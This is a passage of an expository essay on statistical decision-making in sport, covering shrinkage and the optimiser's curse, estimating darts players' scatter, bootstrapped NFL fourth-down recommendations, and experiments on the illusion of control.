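An agent can avoid confounding by choosing at random. If the athlete tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to train, her fitness can't influence the choice, and the difference between her records with and without training estimates its effect. But she takes the worse action on about half her days.

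### Actions with little data

Coaches seldom try field goals from very far away, so there is little evidence about them. The curve that Brill and colleagues fitted to 15,472 field goal attempts gave a 73-yard kick a real chance of success, although nobody had ever made one. They corrected the curve by adding 500 invented misses from long range. This correction is reasonable, but it comes from their knowledge of football and not from the records.

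Analysts can also borrow data from a similar action. Romer used third downs in place of fourth downs, and critics objected that the two might differ. Brill and colleagues tested several models on fourth-down plays left out of the fitting, and the best one used data from both downs. It had a separate curve for each down but gave an advantage in team strength the same effect on both. Third downs therefore seem useful as a supplement, as long as the model allows the two downs to differ.

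### When the best-looking action is overrated

The optimiser's curse arises even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose a team has ten plays that each work half the time, and its estimates of their success rates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the best-looking play appears to work about 54.6% of the time. With 100 plays, the figure would be 57.5%.

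If the ten plays are equally good, the team loses nothing by choosing the one that looks best, unless it passes over a better play that it knows well. For example, a familiar play that works 52% of the time is better than all ten, but about 19 times out of 20 at least one of the ten will look better.

The problem is worse when one action has much less data than the rest. Suppose nine of the plays have errors of 3 points and a new tenth play has an error of 10 points. The new play will look best about a third of the time, and when it does, its estimated success rate will average about 61%.

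The standard correction is to pull each estimate towards the average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. If the true success rates of plays vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected figure is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

If the mean m is 50% and τ is 3 points, an estimate of 56% with an error of 3 points shrinks to 53%, and an estimate of 61% with an error of 10 points shrinks to 50.9%. If m and τ are right and the normal model holds, the corrected figures are right on average, even for the play the team picks. Shrinkage treats rarely tried actions as probably about average, whereas worst-case hedging steers an agent away from them.

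### Estimating a dart player's scatter

Tibshirani and colleagues assumed that a darts player's throws scatter in the same way wherever he aims. This let them estimate his expected score for targets he had not tried. About 50 throws at the inner bullseye are enough to estimate it for every target on the board.

The difficulty is that players record scores and not positions. A score of 12 could be a single 12, a double 6 or a triple 4, and the single 12 alone covers a large area. Tibshirani and colleagues used the *EM algorithm* (short for expectation–maximisation), a standard method for incomplete data. It works as follows in their simplest model:

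1. Guess a value for σ, the standard deviation of the scatter in each direction.
2. For each recorded score, consider all the places where the dart could have landed. Calculate their average squared distance from the target, weighting each place by its probability under the current σ.
3. Average these figures over all the throws and divide by two, because the board has two dimensions. The result is the new σ².
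4. Repeat the second and third steps until σ stops changing.

No round makes the recorded scores less probable than they were under the previous σ.

As an example, Tibshirani, in *simpleEM*, lists 100 scores from his own throws at the centre of the board. Fourteen hit the bullseye, four of them the inner one. If his scatter is normal, the chance of landing within 15.9 millimetres of the centre, the radius of the whole bullseye, is

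1 − exp(−15.9² / 2σ²).

This equals 14% when σ is about 29 millimetres. Changing the number of hits by one standard error either way gives a range for σ of about 26 to 34 millimetres. The EM algorithm also uses the other 86 scores, but he can already conclude from this rough count that he shouldn't aim at the triple 20, which stops being the best target when σ reaches about 17 millimetres.

The method also works for scatter that is wider in one direction. According to *Analysing the standard dartboard*, Tibshirani and colleagues found that their own scatter was tilted, possibly because of the angle of the forearm. In one example of tilted scatter, the best target is the triple 15.

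A player's accuracy can also change over time. *Darts Analysis* (2025) simulates games between amateurs in a tournament, many of whom had little or no experience. Some probably improved during the tournament, so including their early throws would underestimate their later accuracy. Using only recent throws would reduce this error but leave less data. When Brill and colleagues rate kickers, they compromise by gradually reducing the weight of older kicks, so that a kick from 46 kicks ago counts about half as much as the latest one.

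### Professionals and their favourite targets

The data Haugh and Wang used on the top 16 professionals in 2019 show how much accuracy varies between targets. The totals for the four triples the players aimed at are as follows.

| Target | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Triple 20 | 117,600 | 41.2% |
| Triple 19 | 27,709 | 41.7% |
| Triple 18 | 7,717 | 36.9% |
| Triple 17 | 2,461 | 33.5% |

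The triples are all the same size, and the 18 and 19 lie at similar angles, so the shape of the scatter can't explain the gap between their hit rates. Michael van Gerwen hit the triple 20 on 45.3% of attempts and the triple 17 on only 30.2%. Haugh and Wang compared a player with those two rates to an otherwise identical player who hits both targets at the average rate, 37.75%. The first player would beat the second in about 70% of matches of up to 35 legs, because the triple 20 matters far more than the triple 17.

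There is too little data on most doubles to estimate each target separately. The 16 players aimed at double 14 only 312 times, or about 20 times each. If a player's true success rate is 40%, the standard error after 20 throws is 11 percentage points.

Haugh and Wang therefore use shrinkage. For a dart aimed at a double, they count seven possible results: the double itself, the single next to it, the doubles and singles of the two neighbouring numbers, and a miss. They assume that each player's seven probabilities come from a common distribution, called a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α for each result. They choose the α's that make the records of all 16 players most probable, and then estimate a player's chance of result k as

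(αₖ + zₖ) / Σⱼ (αⱼ + zⱼ),

where zₖ is the number of times he got that result. The α's work like extra throws by an average player. This approach is called *empirical Bayes*, because the starting assumptions come from the data. Suppose that the α's for a target amount to 20 extra throws with 8 hits. A player who has hit it 6 times in 10 gets an estimate of 14/30, or 47%. One who has hit it 600 times in 1,000 gets 608/1,020, or just under 60%.

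A second version uses data from the same player's throws at other doubles instead of data from other players. It is useful for doubles 11, 13, 15 and 17, which together had only 232 attempts.

Haugh and Wang tested the models by fitting them to 80% of the throws and predicting the rest, over 20 random splits. For doubles, the average squared error was 0.6672 with one scatter for the whole board, 0.6613 when borrowing from other players and 0.6618 when borrowing from other doubles. Most of the error is luck that no model can remove. Even a forecast with the correct probabilities for James Wade's throws at the double 20 would have an error of 0.658, while giving all seven results equal chances would have one of 0.857.

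These small improvements can add up over a match. If the model that borrows from other players is correct, a player who plans his strategy using the single scatter lowers his chance of winning a 35-leg match by 5.4 percentage points on average, and by 12.1 in the worst case. These figures depend on that model being exactly right, so they probably aren't a reliable measure of what real players lose. But Haugh and Wang found that a player could gain only 2 to 3 points over a match by taking account of the opponent's score, so knowing his own accuracy may be more important to a player than refining his tactics.

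The estimates can also explain choices that look odd. At the 2019 Grand Slam of Darts, Gary Anderson needed 80 and aimed for two double 20s, whereas most players would try a triple 20 and then a double 10. His estimated success rate was 45.5% at the double 20 and 39.1% at the double 10. Wade's rates were 39.4% and 48.3%, and the usual route would have been better for him.

Some features of a player's scatter, such as its tilt, don't show up in the scores. Haugh and Wang created three sets of 100 darts aimed at the triple 20, with scatter tilted one way, tilted the other way and not tilted. Each region got the same number of hits in all three sets. More darts would hardly help, because professionals rarely miss by enough to reveal the tilt. Recording where each dart lands would solve the problem.

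### How certain the fourth-down recommendations are

A coach deciding what to do on fourth down needs to know the chance of each result and the chance of winning the game after it. Brill and colleagues estimated both using data that included 600,825 plays from the 2006 to 2021 seasons. But all plays in a game share the same final result, and there were only 4,101 games with a winner. Their earlier simulations suggest that this makes the data about half as informative as the same number of independent plays.

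They measured the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. They made 101 new datasets by drawing matches at random from the records, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and then drawing spells of possession within each match in the same way. They refitted the whole model to each dataset and counted how many of the 101 versions of the model favoured each decision. They call a recommendation "confident" if at least 83% of the versions agree with it, and "uncertain" if fewer than 67% do.

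In a 2023 game, the Patriots trailed the Colts by four points and needed three yards for a first down, 17 yards from the Colts' goal line. The main model gives these estimates.

| | Chance of success | Chance of winning if it succeeds | Chance of winning if it fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Field goal | 90% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 39.7% |

Going for it raises the estimated chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points. Another analyst, Ben Baldwin, had put the gain at 3.6 points and strongly recommended going for it. But the two options would tie if the chance of winning after a successful attempt were 47.6% instead of 49.9%. Only 56% of the refitted models favoured going for it, and the 90% interval for the gain ran from −4 to 5 points.

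With an interval that wide, the option that looks best may also be overrated. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points in the estimated difference, so if the two options were really equal, the one that looked better would still appear to be ahead by 2.2 points on average.

A larger estimated gain isn't always more certain. In one 2022 game, a field goal looked better for the Bears by 4.2 points, but going for it came out ahead in 40% of the versions. In another game, punting looked better for the Ravens by only 1.3 points, but the interval ran from 0 to 3, and Brill and colleagues were confident in the choice to punt.

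Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, they were confident in 48% of their recommendations and uncertain about 27%. The estimated gain was less than 1 point on 44% of plays, and most of those recommendations were uncertain. They conclude that analysts shouldn't criticise coaches for ignoring uncertain recommendations. That is a fair rule for assigning blame, but a coach still has to choose. If his estimates are unbiased and he has allowed for overrating, the option with the higher estimate is still the better one, even when the difference is small.

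The evidence still supports the charge that coaches are too cautious, but on fewer plays. Coaches kicked 91% of the time when Brill and colleagues were confident that they should, but went for it only 49% of the time when Brill and colleagues were confident that they should do that. Random errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Confounding might explain some of the difference. Coaches may go for it mainly when they have a good play or only inches to go, which would make going for it look better than it is on the occasions when they kick. Bootstrapping wouldn't reveal this bias, because it measures the error from having a limited number of matches, and every resampled history contains the same bias. If the bias were large, though, success rates should have fallen as teams began to go for it more often, because the extra attempts would have been less promising.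 Brill and colleagues report that the rate hasn't declined. This is only indirect evidence, since attacks may have improved or the extra attempts may have needed fewer yards, but it makes it less likely that the bias explains the whole difference.

The estimates would also become out of date if many coaches followed the recommendations. The model estimates a team's chance of winning from matches in which coaches usually kicked, and that chance will change if both teams start to gamble more.

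### Judging one's own influence

Most people have no model and must judge their influence from experience. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an *illusion of control*, in which people treat a game of chance as though skill could affect it. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* (Goodie and Young, 2007) reports her finding that people's confidence and bets changed with superficial features of the game, such as whether the cards had familiar symbols or whether the players had practised on a device like a roulette wheel. Someone with this illusion believes that p(o|a) differs between actions when it is the same for all of them.

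Such a belief is hard to test when someone always acts on it. A basketball player who bounces the ball three times before every free throw has no record of shooting without the bounces, so she can't discover that they make no difference.

Later work found limits to the illusion. Jonathan Koehler and colleagues reported in 1994 that the illusion was not robust when people faced a series of gambles rather than just one. In a 1995 study of simulated blackjack, people bet more when they could choose whether to take another card, but not when they could choose the dealer. Taking a card can affect the chance of winning, so people were at least responding to the right kind of choice.

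But bets aren't a direct measure of perceived influence, because someone may bet more if he overestimates his chance of winning or likes betting on himself. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found evidence of both in 1991. They let people bet either on their own answer to a question or on a lottery whose odds matched their stated confidence in the answer. When people were confident, they tended to choose their own answers. They were also overconfident, so this preference cost them 15% of their expected earnings. Heath and Tversky attributed the preference to *competence*, meaning that people like to bet on subjects they feel they know.

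Goodie and Young tested a rival explanation, *control*. They say a task has control if people could learn to do it better, whether or not they have. Their notion of control is closer to what Baccelli calls influence than to full control over a probability. The two explanations lead to different predictions about people who could learn a skill but haven't.

In their experiments, students compared pairs of American states or cities, for example by population, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then accepted or refused bets that would be fair if their confidence was accurate. In one format, a student who was 75% confident could win 100 points or lose 300. One group knew they were betting on their own answers. The other group saw what looked like a random draw with a 75% chance of winning, but the computer secretly settled the bet by checking whether the student's earlier answer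 was correct. The bets therefore differed only in where the uncertainty appeared to come from.

| | Participants | Accepted bets on answers | Accepted "random" bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 226 | 75.8% | 55.5% |
| Third experiment | 185 | 71.9% | 45.6% |

In all four versions of the first experiment, the group betting on its own answers accepted more bets at every level of confidence.

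The second experiment tested whether competence affected betting, using five sets of questions of varying difficulty. Groups with easier questions accepted more bets, and the correlation between a group's accuracy and its betting was above 0.95. But those groups were also more confident. At a given level of confidence, more accurate groups didn't consistently bet more. More accurate individuals bet slightly more in one of the two versions, with a correlation of 0.18, but not in the other.

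Goodie and Young also asked the students in the third experiment how much they could do within a week to improve. The group betting on answers gave much higher ratings than the other group but felt slightly less competent. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people bet more readily on tasks they could learn, but much weaker evidence that already having learned them matters too. Heath and Tversky may have found a larger effect of competence because they selected an unusual sample. Of the 110 people they screened, only 25 felt above average at predicting either football or politics and below average at the other.

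On average, the students in the third experiment judged their odds accurately. Their average confidence was 75.9%, and they were right 75.1% of the time. They bet after answering, when they could no longer influence the result. Goodie and Young suggest that people may accept risks on learnable tasks because practice improves their future chances. That could be a good reason outside the laboratory, but here the students saw the correct answer whether or not they took the bet.

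The experiments used points instead of money and covered only probabilities of at least one half, so the effect might be different for a long shot with a large prize. If the effect extends to sport, an observer can't infer an athlete's beliefs by comparing her bets on herself with her bets on a lottery, because she may prefer to bet on herself even when she thinks the odds are the same.
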